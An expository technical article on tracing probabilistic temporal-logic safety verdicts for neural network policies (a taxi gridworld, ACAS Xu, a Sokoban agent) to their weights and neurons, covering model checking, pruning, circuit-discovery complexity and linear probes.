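# Relating Logical Safety Specifications to the Structure of Neural Network Policies

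## Policies, environments and safety formulas

A neural network policy is a network of numerical weights that chooses a machine's next action from a description of its current situation. Engineers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in an environment and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that its actions earn more reward. A safety specification is a logical formula about what may happen as the machine acts over time, for instance that a taxi almost never runs out of fuel on the road. Programs called model checkers can often decide whether a given policy satisfies such a formula. Identifying which weights or neurons are responsible for the result is much harder, because the formula is about taxis and fuel, while the network's weights and neurons are not labeled with these concepts. Work on this problem draws on formal verification, the branch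 of computer science that proves statements about programs and hardware, and on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

### The taxi and its environment

The running example is a small taxi problem from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which presented a tool for training and checking policies. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) used the problem to find out which connections inside a network matter for safety, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the rules. The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid, picking up passengers in one place and dropping them off in another. Every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel, and leaving the station refills the tank to 10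 units. The episode ends if the tank is empty. A single job from the start position uses a full tank, so a taxi with two jobs has to refuel at least twice.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state; a finite set of actions; and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action available there. A state of the taxi is a list of integers called features: the taxi's coordinates, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, and how many jobs the taxi has done. The six actions are north, east, south, west, pick up and drop. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, divides each step of an MDP in two: first an action is selected, then the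 next state is drawn at random according to the probabilities for that action. In the taxi problem, the next passenger appears at a random location once a job is finished.

An MDP also has a reward function, which is used in training but can be ignored in verification. The reward that Gross and colleagues list for the taxi depends on pick-ups, drop-offs and the distance to the passenger or the destination. It does not include fuel, which can affect training only indirectly, because an empty tank ends the episode early.

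### The policy as a network

A policy is the rule that selects the action. It is deterministic if it always selects the same action in the same state, and memoryless if the selection depends only on the current state, not on how the machine got there. Most of the policies discussed below are both, and are therefore functions from states to actions.

The function takes the form of a ReLU network, after the "rectified linear unit" relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a state *s*, a network with *k* layers computes

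h₀ = s

hᵢ = relu(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for each i from 1 to k − 1

N(s) = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Each Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, and each bᵢ is a list of constants called biases. The entries of hᵢ are the neurons of the *i*-th hidden layer, and a neuron's activation is its value on a given input. A neuron is on when its activation is positive and off when it is zero. The last line yields one number for each action, and the policy takes the action with the largest number. Even a small network of this kind has too many weights and biases to understand by inspection. A network with the taxi's ten features as inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and six outputs has 1,606 of them.

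Such a network could represent a fact about fuel with a pair of neurons, one with activation relu(fuel − 3) and the other with activation relu(fuel − 4). With 7 units in the tank, the activations are 4 and 3, so their difference is 1. With 2 units, both neurons are off and the difference is 0. The difference is 1 whenever the tank holds at least 4 units and 0 otherwise, so the next layer can use it as a test for "enough fuel". Gross gives this construction as a recipe for writing weights deliberately, and ordinary training does not ensure that a network will contain anything this simple.

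The largest output may belong to an action that the state does not allow. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so a little of the behaviour can come from outside the weights. A policy also need not receive the state itself. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of intensive care whose states are bare identification numbers, while the policy receives 47 clinical features for each state. An observation function maps each state to its features, and the policy maps these observations, rather than the states, to actions.

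### The induced Markov chain

An MDP alone does not determine the probability of an event such as running out of fuel, because that probability also depends on which actions are chosen. Fixing a policy π, which chooses an action in every state, gives the induced Markov chain. This chain moves from *s* to *s′* with probability Tr(s, π(s), s′), where Tr is the MDP's transition function. A path is an infinite sequence of states that the chain can pass through.

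The chain is often far smaller than the MDP, because a policy doesn't take most of the actions it could. The taxi's MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions. Under one trained policy that Gross and colleagues examined, the taxi can reach only 252 states, with 507 transitions between them. The probability that it ever runs out of fuel is then 0, and the probability that it finishes two jobs is 1.

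A stochastic policy draws its action at random from a distribution, so the chain weights each action's transitions by the probability of the action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which the policy takes an action with probability 0.3 and that action leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, which adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state. In a wall-climbing game, the same trained network had a collision probability of 0 when it always took its most likely action and 1 when it drew actions from its distribution. A verification result therefore applies to a network combined with a specific rule for choosing actions from its outputs.

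### Formulas about what happens over time

The smallest pieces of a specification are atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false in a state. "The tank is empty" is one, and in the taxi model it holds in exactly the states where the fuel feature is 0. The MDP has a labelling function that records which atomic propositions hold in each state. Words such as "not" and "and" combine atomic propositions into larger statements about a single state, for example "a passenger is on board and fuel is below 4".

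Safety, though, concerns whole paths, which temporal logic can describe. *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the widely used model checker PRISM, explains the logic's operators in plain language. "Eventually *unsafe*", written F unsafe, is true of a path if *unsafe* holds in some state along it. "Always *safe*", written G safe, is true if *safe* holds in every state. "*A* until *B*" is true if *B* holds at some point and *A* holds in every state before that. Each operator can have a step limit, so F≤7 means "within seven steps".

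Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, places a bound on the probability of the paths for which such a statement is true. It goes back to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, whose opening example is a requirement that a service follow a request within 2 seconds with at least 98% probability. The formula

P≤0.01 (F unsafe)

means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01. If *safe* is the negation of *unsafe*, then P≥0.99 (G safe) is the same requirement in other words. One can also ask for the probability itself instead of a yes or no, and the number then settles every bound of the same form. On an MDP with no policy fixed, PRISM reads a bound as a demand on all possible policies, which the taxi would fail at once, since some policies never go near the gas station. The formulas in question here concern one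 policy and its chain.

"Until" can express requirements that are easy to miss. Gross wanted a taxi that completes both jobs and, up to that point, never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1 (¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". Gross checked six networks whose weights a language model had written for the simpler aim of finishing two jobs. All six finished both jobs with probability 1, so they were equally good at that goal. Four also met the fuel requirement, but the other two met it with probability 0.

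### A worked example

Suppose a machine in state *s* can take action *a* or action *b*. Each action may lead to the goal, lead to an unsafe state, or leave the machine in *s*, where it must choose again. The run ends when the machine reaches the goal or the unsafe state.

| Action | Goal | Unsafe | Stays in *s* | Ever unsafe | P≤0.01 (F unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | about 2.2% | fails |
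| *b* | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.496 | about 0.8% | holds |

The fifth column takes a short calculation. Let *x* be the probability of ever becoming unsafe when the policy takes *a* in *s*. Either the accident happens on this step, with probability 0.02, or the machine stays where it is, with probability 0.08, and faces the same risk *x* again. A memoryless deterministic policy will make the same choice each time, so

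x = 0.02 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217.

For *b*, the equation is x = 0.004 + 0.496x, so x = 0.004/0.504 ≈ 0.0079. The risk of *b* on a single step is only 0.4%, but the machine stays put about half the time and then repeats *b*, so the total risk is nearly double that. With a bound of 0.005, an inspector who checked only one step would wrongly pass *b*. Forejt and colleagues give equations of the same kind for every state of a model, and model checkers solve or approximate the whole system.

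Reward can favour the unsafe choice. Suppose the machine earns 1 on the step that takes it to the goal, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9, a common device called discounting. Then *a* is worth about 0.97 and *b* about 0.90, because *a* usually gets there at once. Training that succeeds perfectly on this reward produces a policy that violates the formula. (With a discount factor closer to 1, above roughly 0.984, the order reverses.)

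Whether the policy satisfies the formula depends only on which of two network outputs is larger, the one for *a* or the one for *b*. If the output for *a* is 3.1 and the output for *b* is 3.0, the policy takes *a* and the formula fails. Raising the bias of *b*'s output by 0.2 makes the policy take *b*, and the formula holds. Adding 100 to both outputs changes nothing. A stochastic policy could shift gradually between the two actions, but there would still be a threshold at which the formula fails. The formula would hold as long as the policy took *a* in no more than about 8.8% of its choices in *s*, and *b* in the rest.

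### Three questions

Checking whether the policy satisfies the formula takes two lines of arithmetic in the example. For the taxi, a model checker can build the induced chain and compute the answer.

A separate question is which parts of the network produce this result. In the worked example, answering it means finding the weights and neurons that put *b*'s output above *a*'s in state *s*. For the taxi, it means finding the parts that send the car to the gas station in time, across all 252 states the policy can reach, even though the training signal never included fuel. Knowing that the probability of an empty tank is 0 does not help locate these parts.

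Someone might claim that a particular neuron keeps the taxi from running out of fuel. Gross proposes testing such claims by disabling the neuron, checking the policy again, and seeing whether the formula now fails. Gross and Spieker test connections in much the same way, by pruning them (setting their weights to zero). The recomputed probability is exact up to small numerical error, so the test shows what happens when that part is missing. But the claim usually involves more than that. It may imply that the neuron responds only to low fuel, or that the rest of the network plays no part, and a proof would have to cover every input to which the claim applies.

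Engineers, certifiers, clinicians and interpretability researchers need different answers. Gross and colleagues have in mind an engineer who is training a policy and wants to know, at any stage, whether it has the required properties yet. If it doesn't, the engineer will also want to know what to repair. Certifiers, who decide whether others may rely on a system, first need the verdict and grounds for believing that the model behind it resembles the world. An explanation of the network's internals is useful to them only to the extent that someone can check it. Clinicians are in a similar position. In the sepsis study, Gross trained a policy that reached the best survival probability possible in the model, then found that it relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition. Survival figures would not have revealed this, and a doctor would have good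 reason to care about it. Interpretability researchers start from the network itself, and a formula with a known verdict is valuable to them because it gives them something definite to explain in terms of the neurons.

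## Why a safety formula does not point to particular weights

Several obstacles make it hard to trace the verdict on a policy to the weights responsible for it. They are largely independent, so overcoming one leaves the others in place.

### Single steps and whole runs

A PCTL formula bounds the probability of an event over a whole run, whereas the network computes one action at a time. Suppose a policy makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.1% on every step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one such mistake in 1,000 steps is

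1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If the formula allows a probability of only 1% over the same 1,000 steps, the error rate per step can be at most

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00001,

or about 0.001%. Rates this low are hard to tell apart by inspecting single decisions. A tester who examined 10,000 decisions would probably find no mistake at a rate of 0.001%. More often than not, the tester would also find none at 0.005%, which gives nearly a 5% chance of failure over the run and so violates the formula.

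The arithmetic does not depend much on the steps being independent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) derives the same expression, 1 − (1 − q)^K, for any system that errs with probability q at each of K steps, given no error so far, and can never undo an error. The budget of 0.001% per step requires even weaker assumptions. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so 1,000 steps with a risk of 0.001% each can't exceed 1% in total. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality to divide a total risk among separate constraints. The division can be too strict because, as *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows, the sum counts every step that a run spends outside the safe set, although a run that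 stays there for ten steps has violated the formula only once. Researchers often accept this strictness when they train policies. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a bound on ever reaching an unsafe state is so hard to optimise directly that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Even a network trained for safety may therefore never have been trained on the formula itself.

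For real policies, the simple calculation can be too high or too low. A deterministic policy repeats its mistake whenever it returns to the same state. A mistake can also lead to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell for policies that learn by imitating an expert. In this bound, the loss grows as εH², where ε is the error rate per step and H is the number of steps. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case. How much compounding errors matter in practice varies. In experiments with robot policies, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that they played a significant role only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations.

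Recovery has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run has a 3% chance of an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at each step. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive, even though the error rate is the same. The weights that correct a mistake can therefore affect whether a policy satisfies the formula as much as the weights that cause it.

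The moment of failure is also a poor guide. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to judge failed runs of software and computer-use agents, and in 84.1% of them the final step looked correct on its own. Wang and colleagues, who also used a language model as annotator, placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through a run. These labels are approximate, but an engineer who studied only the network's activations at the time of failure would often be examining the wrong step.

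### The same weights in another environment

The worked example in the previous section had a network that took action *b* in state *s*, with a risk of about 0.8%, and satisfied the formula P≤0.01 (F unsafe). Suppose the same network now acts in an environment where *b* leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.02 instead of 0.004, and leaves the machine in *s* with probability 0.48. The equation becomes

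x = 0.02 + 0.48x, which gives x = 0.02/0.52 ≈ 0.038.

The formula fails even though no weight has changed. The weights determine the preference for *b* over *a*, but whether that preference is safe depends on the transition probabilities, which are not part of the network.

The importance of a single weight also depends on the MDP. A weight that affects only the actions chosen in the 8,324 states that the trained taxi never reaches has no effect on whether the policy satisfies the formula, however large the weight is. If the taxi started with a half-empty tank, some of those states might become reachable, and the same weight could determine whether the taxi gets to the station. Gross and Spieker therefore include the MDP as an input to their pruning method, along with the policy and the formula, and restrict the method to environments that someone has modeled.

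### Many networks for one policy

A hidden neuron with a single incoming weight of 0.2, no bias and an outgoing weight of 5 contributes 5 × relu(0.2*x*) to the next layer, which equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing the incoming weight to 2 and the outgoing weight to 0.5 gives 0.5 × relu(2*x*), which is the same function. In general, relu(*cz*) = *c* × relu(*z*) for every positive number *c*, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* does not change any of the network's outputs. A network with 64 hidden neurons allows 64 independent adjustments of this kind.

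Pruning by size still treats the two neurons differently. The version that Gross and Spieker tested removes the weights of smallest magnitude in a chosen layer first. If the other weights in the layer are around 1, it removes the incoming weight of 0.2 early and the incoming weight of 2 near the end. In the following layer the order of the neurons is reversed, because 0.5 is removed before 5. An experimenter could reach opposite conclusions about a neuron's importance from two networks with identical behaviour. The probability that a model checker computes after pruning is correct for the pruned network, but the ranking that determined which weights to remove has no basis in behaviour.

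Rescaling leaves some properties unchanged. The product of the incoming and outgoing weights is 1 for both neurons, both are on for the same inputs, and setting either activation to zero has the same effect on the output. But the size of the activation changes. When *x* is 3, it is 0.6 in one network and 6 in the other. Clamping the activation at 1 also has different effects, sending 5 to the next layer in one network and 0.5 in the other.

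Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 32 neurons has 32! possible orders, about 2.6 × 10^35, so "neuron 17" identifies a particular neuron only within one set of weights. An engineer who retrains the taxi's network from a different random start has no reason to expect neuron 17 to compute the same thing.

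Rescaling and reordering are only two sources of this freedom. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, remark that infinitely many networks compute any given function. Many functions yield the same policy, since only the largest output counts, and many policies satisfy the same formula. One can still ask which parts of a given network determine whether it satisfies the formula. But if the answer changes when a different network implements the same function, it describes the implementation rather than the function.

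### Neurons with several roles, and roles with several neurons

Neurons in trained networks often don't stand for one thing each, which makes it harder to link a formula to particular weights. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the neurons of language models as polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires for unrelated inputs. A polysemantic neuron in the taxi's network might be on when fuel is low and also when a passenger is waiting in one corner of the grid. Removing it could make the taxi run out of fuel, and so violate the formula, either because the taxi no longer responds to low fuel or because it wastes fuel driving to the wrong corner.

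One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation. Suppose two neurons represent three facts. Low fuel gives the pattern (1, 0), a passenger on board gives (0, 1), and being next to the gas station gives (1, 1). If only one fact holds at a time, the next layer can distinguish them, even though each neuron responds to two facts. But if fuel is low while a passenger is on board, the patterns add up to (1, 1), which the next layer cannot distinguish from being next to the station. Superposition works well when such combinations are rare in training, but a safety formula may be about one of them, like the requirement never to carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel.

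Conversely, several neurons can share one role. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the output for driving towards the station, and a margin of 0.5 is enough to select that action. Disabling both neurons changes the action, but disabling either one alone does not, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Larger systems show some of this resilience. Wang and colleagues report an experiment by Rubey and others, who introduced random two-bit faults into a model's weights in 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and finished the task at a higher cost, but a few faults caused meaningful errors in otherwise normal behaviour.

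Removing parts one at a time can mislead in the other direction as well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines its six components by exclusive or (XOR), written ⊕, which is 1 when an odd number of the terms are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂. The component v₁ computes this alone. Together, v₁, v₂ and v₃ also give the right output, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, so all three look essential, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. The pair v₂ and v₄ also computes x₂. So v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ are both complete explanations of the same output, with no component in common, and we have no reason, from the output, to call either one the real one.

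### Terms with no counterpart in the network

"The tank is empty" is a label defined by the MDP's labelling function, and nothing in training ensures that the network contains a matching quantity. A taxi that stopped at the gas station at a fixed point in every job could avoid an empty tank without using its fuel reading, if the routes were short enough. The formula about fuel would hold, but the neurons responsible would respond to location and to whether a passenger was on board. Someone looking for "the fuel neuron" would find nothing, or would find a neuron that happens to correlate with fuel.

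The temporal part of the formula corresponds even less to anything the network computes. Gross and Spieker trained their policies by deep Q-learning, in which each output estimates the future reward from taking an action, not the probability of an accident. Some internal quantity may track risk closely enough to be useful, for instance if accidents end the episode and so reduce the total reward, but researchers have to check this for each network.

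Fuel is one of the inputs to the taxi's policy, so its value is easy to recover from the early layers whether or not the later layers use it. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to read a concept from activations, but a probe's success does not show that the network uses the concept.

### What is hard to compute

Searching for the responsible neurons may also take too long. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given a short piece of evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

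Sälzer and Lange study the basic question in verifying a ReLU network, which is whether any input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets other given linear conditions. For example, can the taxi's output for "pick up" ever be the largest when fuel is below 4? The question is in NP because a guess about which neurons are on can be checked in polynomial time. The guess turns each ReLU into either the identity or zero, which makes the whole network linear, and linear programming then finds a suitable input or shows that this pattern allows none. But 64 neurons have 2^64 patterns, about 1.8 × 10^19. If all activations are the identity, there is only one pattern, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that linear programming settles the question at once.

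To show that the problem is NP-complete, Sälzer and Lange turn a known hard problem into a network. The hard problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. Subtracting a value from 1 gives "not". Adding up the clauses gives "and", because the sum reaches the number of clauses only if all of them hold. A further piece keeps the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. An input that produces the target output then exists exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve the hard problem fast. Katz and colleagues had published a proof along these lines in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repair its gaps. They also show that the problem remains NP-complete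 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

A program can run the taxi's network on all 252 reachable states, so this difficulty does not arise there. It does arise for continuous inputs, such as speeds and angles, and for any claim about every possible input.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour. It defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons, and calls a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output with all other neurons removed.

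| Problem | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most *u* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives every removal of up to *k* neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | polynomial | open |
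| Find neurons that are strongly active on one list of inputs and not on another | polynomial | not settled |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short proofs. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. It appears in the table because the condition has two stages, in that a circuit must exist and it must agree with the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit requires solving a verification problem of the kind Sälzer and Lange studied. Keeping the network shallow does not make the search for small circuits tractable. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

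These worst-case results show that no method is fast on every network, but they don't establish how hard the search is on the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Small networks can still be searched exhaustively for small sets of neurons. A network with 64 hidden neurons has about 7.6 million sets of five, and a computer can try each of them on 252 states. For the NP-complete problems, programs that solve logical satisfiability problems often do well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them. They also prove that testing a given set of suspect neurons for redundancy, as in the third row, is feasible if the set is small. A good hypothesis about where to look therefore makes the task much easier than starting from the whole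 network.

### Does the structure matter?

One might therefore ignore the weights and argue that verifying the behaviour is enough. Two networks that choose the same action in every reachable state induce the same Markov chain, so they have the same probability of an accident, whatever their neurons are doing. Explaining the neurons cannot make that probability any more certain. Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute between functionalists, who explain a mind by what it computes, and implementationists, who explain it by the circuits that do the computing. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) apply complexity results to that dispute. They prove that the search for circuits stays hard even with many practical obstacles removed, and that approximation does not make it tractable.

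Those who think a network's internal structure matters reply that the chain is only a model. Two taxi networks may agree on all 252 states and differ in a state that the model leaves out, such as one with a tank of 12 units. If one network applies a general test for low fuel and the other has learned a suitable action for each familiar state, there is reason to expect them to behave differently outside the model, even though both receive the same verdict. Understanding the mechanism could also help an engineer see what to repair.

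The behavioural view seems correct about whether a policy satisfies the formula in the modelled environment. Outside that environment, the structural view has a real advantage, but a smaller one than its defenders sometimes suppose. The weights determine what the policy will do on any input, including one that nobody modelled, but not what will happen next in the world, so a claim about safety still needs assumptions about the new environment. An explanation tested only on familiar inputs may also fail on unfamiliar ones, where it was supposed to help. An engineer can also get part of the advantage without any interpretation by enlarging the MDP, adding starting states, or running a verifier over a region of inputs.

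### Testing a claimed relation

If a researcher claims that five particular neurons keep the taxi from running out of fuel, the easiest check is to rewrite the network and repeat the analysis. The rewrite multiplies each neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random positive number, divides its outgoing weights by the same number, and shuffles the neurons within each layer. The analysis should select the same five neurons in their new positions. If it selects others, the method depends on the scale or order of the weights, and its result does not support the claim.

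The next step is Gross's test, which disables the neurons and checks the policy again. If disabling all five leaves the probability at 0, either they are not needed or the network has a substitute for them. Disabling subsets as well as single neurons guards against errors like those in the XOR example. The replacement value also matters, because setting a neuron to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal operation. Hadad and colleagues therefore test whether a circuit still agrees with the network over a range of replacement values. Even if the probability rises, testing whether the neurons detect low fuel requires a more specific experiment. For example, one could give them the activations they would have with 2 units in the tank and see whether a taxi with 9 units turns towards the station.

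Testing the account on new inputs shows whether it holds beyond the cases that suggested it. In experiments on image networks, Hadad and colleagues found that after tiny changes to the input, circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network. Ladner and Althoff found similar fragility in replacement networks, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer of a language model so that people can read their features. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either set. For one replacement network for the language model GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym lowered this ratio from 1 to 0.27 in the worst layer. GPT-2's predicted next word also changed in 21% of such cases, so part of the instability comes from the model rather than the interpretation. For the taxi, the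 researcher could test the account on fuel levels, starting positions and passenger locations that were not used to choose the five neurons.

Finally, the five neurons should be compared with random sets of the same size. Disabling five random neurons may also make the taxi run out of fuel, because a damaged policy drives aimlessly. Gross and Spieker pruned connections at random in ten samples and found that safety deteriorated quickly, so a failure after pruning is weak evidence about any particular connection. For a fair comparison, the researcher draws a few hundred random sets of five from the same layers, with a similar total effect on the outputs, and recomputes the probability with each set disabled. If the formula also fails for a third of these sets, the researcher has shown that the taxi needs the original five neurons to drive, but not that they have anything to do with fuel.

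## Tying the terms of the specification to what the network represents

A model checker can evaluate P≤0.01 (F unsafe) only after someone has decided how to tell whether *unsafe* holds in a given state. This decision is called grounding the atomic proposition, and a mistake in it affects every later step. Its difficulty depends mostly on whether the proposition's truth can be read from the model's variables, from the network's input, or only from the network's activations.

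### Named variables and input bounds

The taxi is the easy case because its state includes a fuel feature, which determines whether any proposition about fuel is true. The engineer only has to choose the number below which fuel counts as low. But this defines the proposition in terms of the state, and a policy may receive a different input. Suppose the taxi's gauge showed fuel only in steps of two, rounded up. The policy would then receive the same reading for 3 and 4 units of fuel. A model checker could still evaluate a formula about fuel below 4, since it has the true state, but no neuron could compute "fuel below 4" from the gauge.

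When inputs are continuous, a proposition usually becomes a region of the input space. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers trained 45 small networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ in feet to the other aircraft, called the intruder; the angle θ from the aircraft's own heading to the intruder; the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own; and the two speeds in feet per second. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Unlike the policies described so far, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

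Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017. One of them requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400

0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4

−π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005

100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400

0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400

⟹ the score for "strong right" is the lowest of the five.

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left of the nose and flying almost exactly the opposite way. "Near" is defined as 250 to 400 feet, so a proof of the property does not establish what the network advises at 450 feet, or when the headings differ by one more degree. The property also has no temporal operator. It requires a particular advisory but does not cover how the two aircraft then move, which determines whether the advisory prevents a collision.

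### Probing for a concept in camera input

A proposition such as "there is an obstacle ahead" has no comparable set of bounds when the input comes from a camera. Even a colour image of 50 by 50 pixels consists of 7,500 numbers, and the obstacle may be a van at noon or a fallen branch at night. Bounds on the pixels around one photograph describe only near copies of that photograph. The proposition may be easier to define in terms of the network's activations, because the layers have already turned the pixels into the information the task requires.

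The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which takes the activations of one layer as its input. If *g* is the vector of activations, the probe has a vector w_k for each class *k*, computes the products w_k · g, and selects the class with the largest one. An experimenter uses it as follows:

1. Run the policy and record the chosen layer's activations in each state.
2. Label the states from a source other than the network, such as a simulator or a person.
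3. Fit the vectors w_k on part of the data, usually by logistic regression.
4. Test the probe on new runs, and compare it with a probe that receives the raw input. If the second probe does equally well, the first may have worked out the concept for itself.
5. Add a vector w_k to the activations while the policy is running, and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the concept were present.

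Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied this procedure to a policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The policy is not memoryless, and each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. They probed for two concepts: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has four directions and a fifth class, "never", for squares where the event does not happen again in the episode.

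These labels describe the future, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. "Never" is close to the temporal logic formula G ¬(player on this square). If the square were dangerous, that label would be a safety statement about the rest of the run. A network need not contain anything that corresponds to the temporal part of a specification, but this one apparently does, at least in a game without randomness.

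The smallest probes had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because most squares belong to the class "never". If 90% of squares did, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds. A probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1 of only about 0.19. Probes on the network's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved its score, which suggests that the network stores its information about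 a square at that square.

For the last step, the researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each kind. The policy normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the policy solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

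| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the player's route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five draws, so some must have redirected the policy in many levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the policy avoid it. The clearest evidence comes from the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors rarely worked. Bush and colleagues also found that the probes' scores rose when the policy had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect if it were still refining a plan.

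### Decodable and used

A concept can be decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, even if the policy doesn't use it. For example, take the taxi that stops for fuel at a fixed point in every job. Suppose one layer of its policy has a neuron h₁ equal to the fuel level and a neuron h₂ that is on at that fixed point, and the output for driving to the station is 3h₂. A probe with vector (1, 0) reads the fuel level without error, but adding any multiple of that vector to the activations leaves the output unchanged because the next layer doesn't use h₁.

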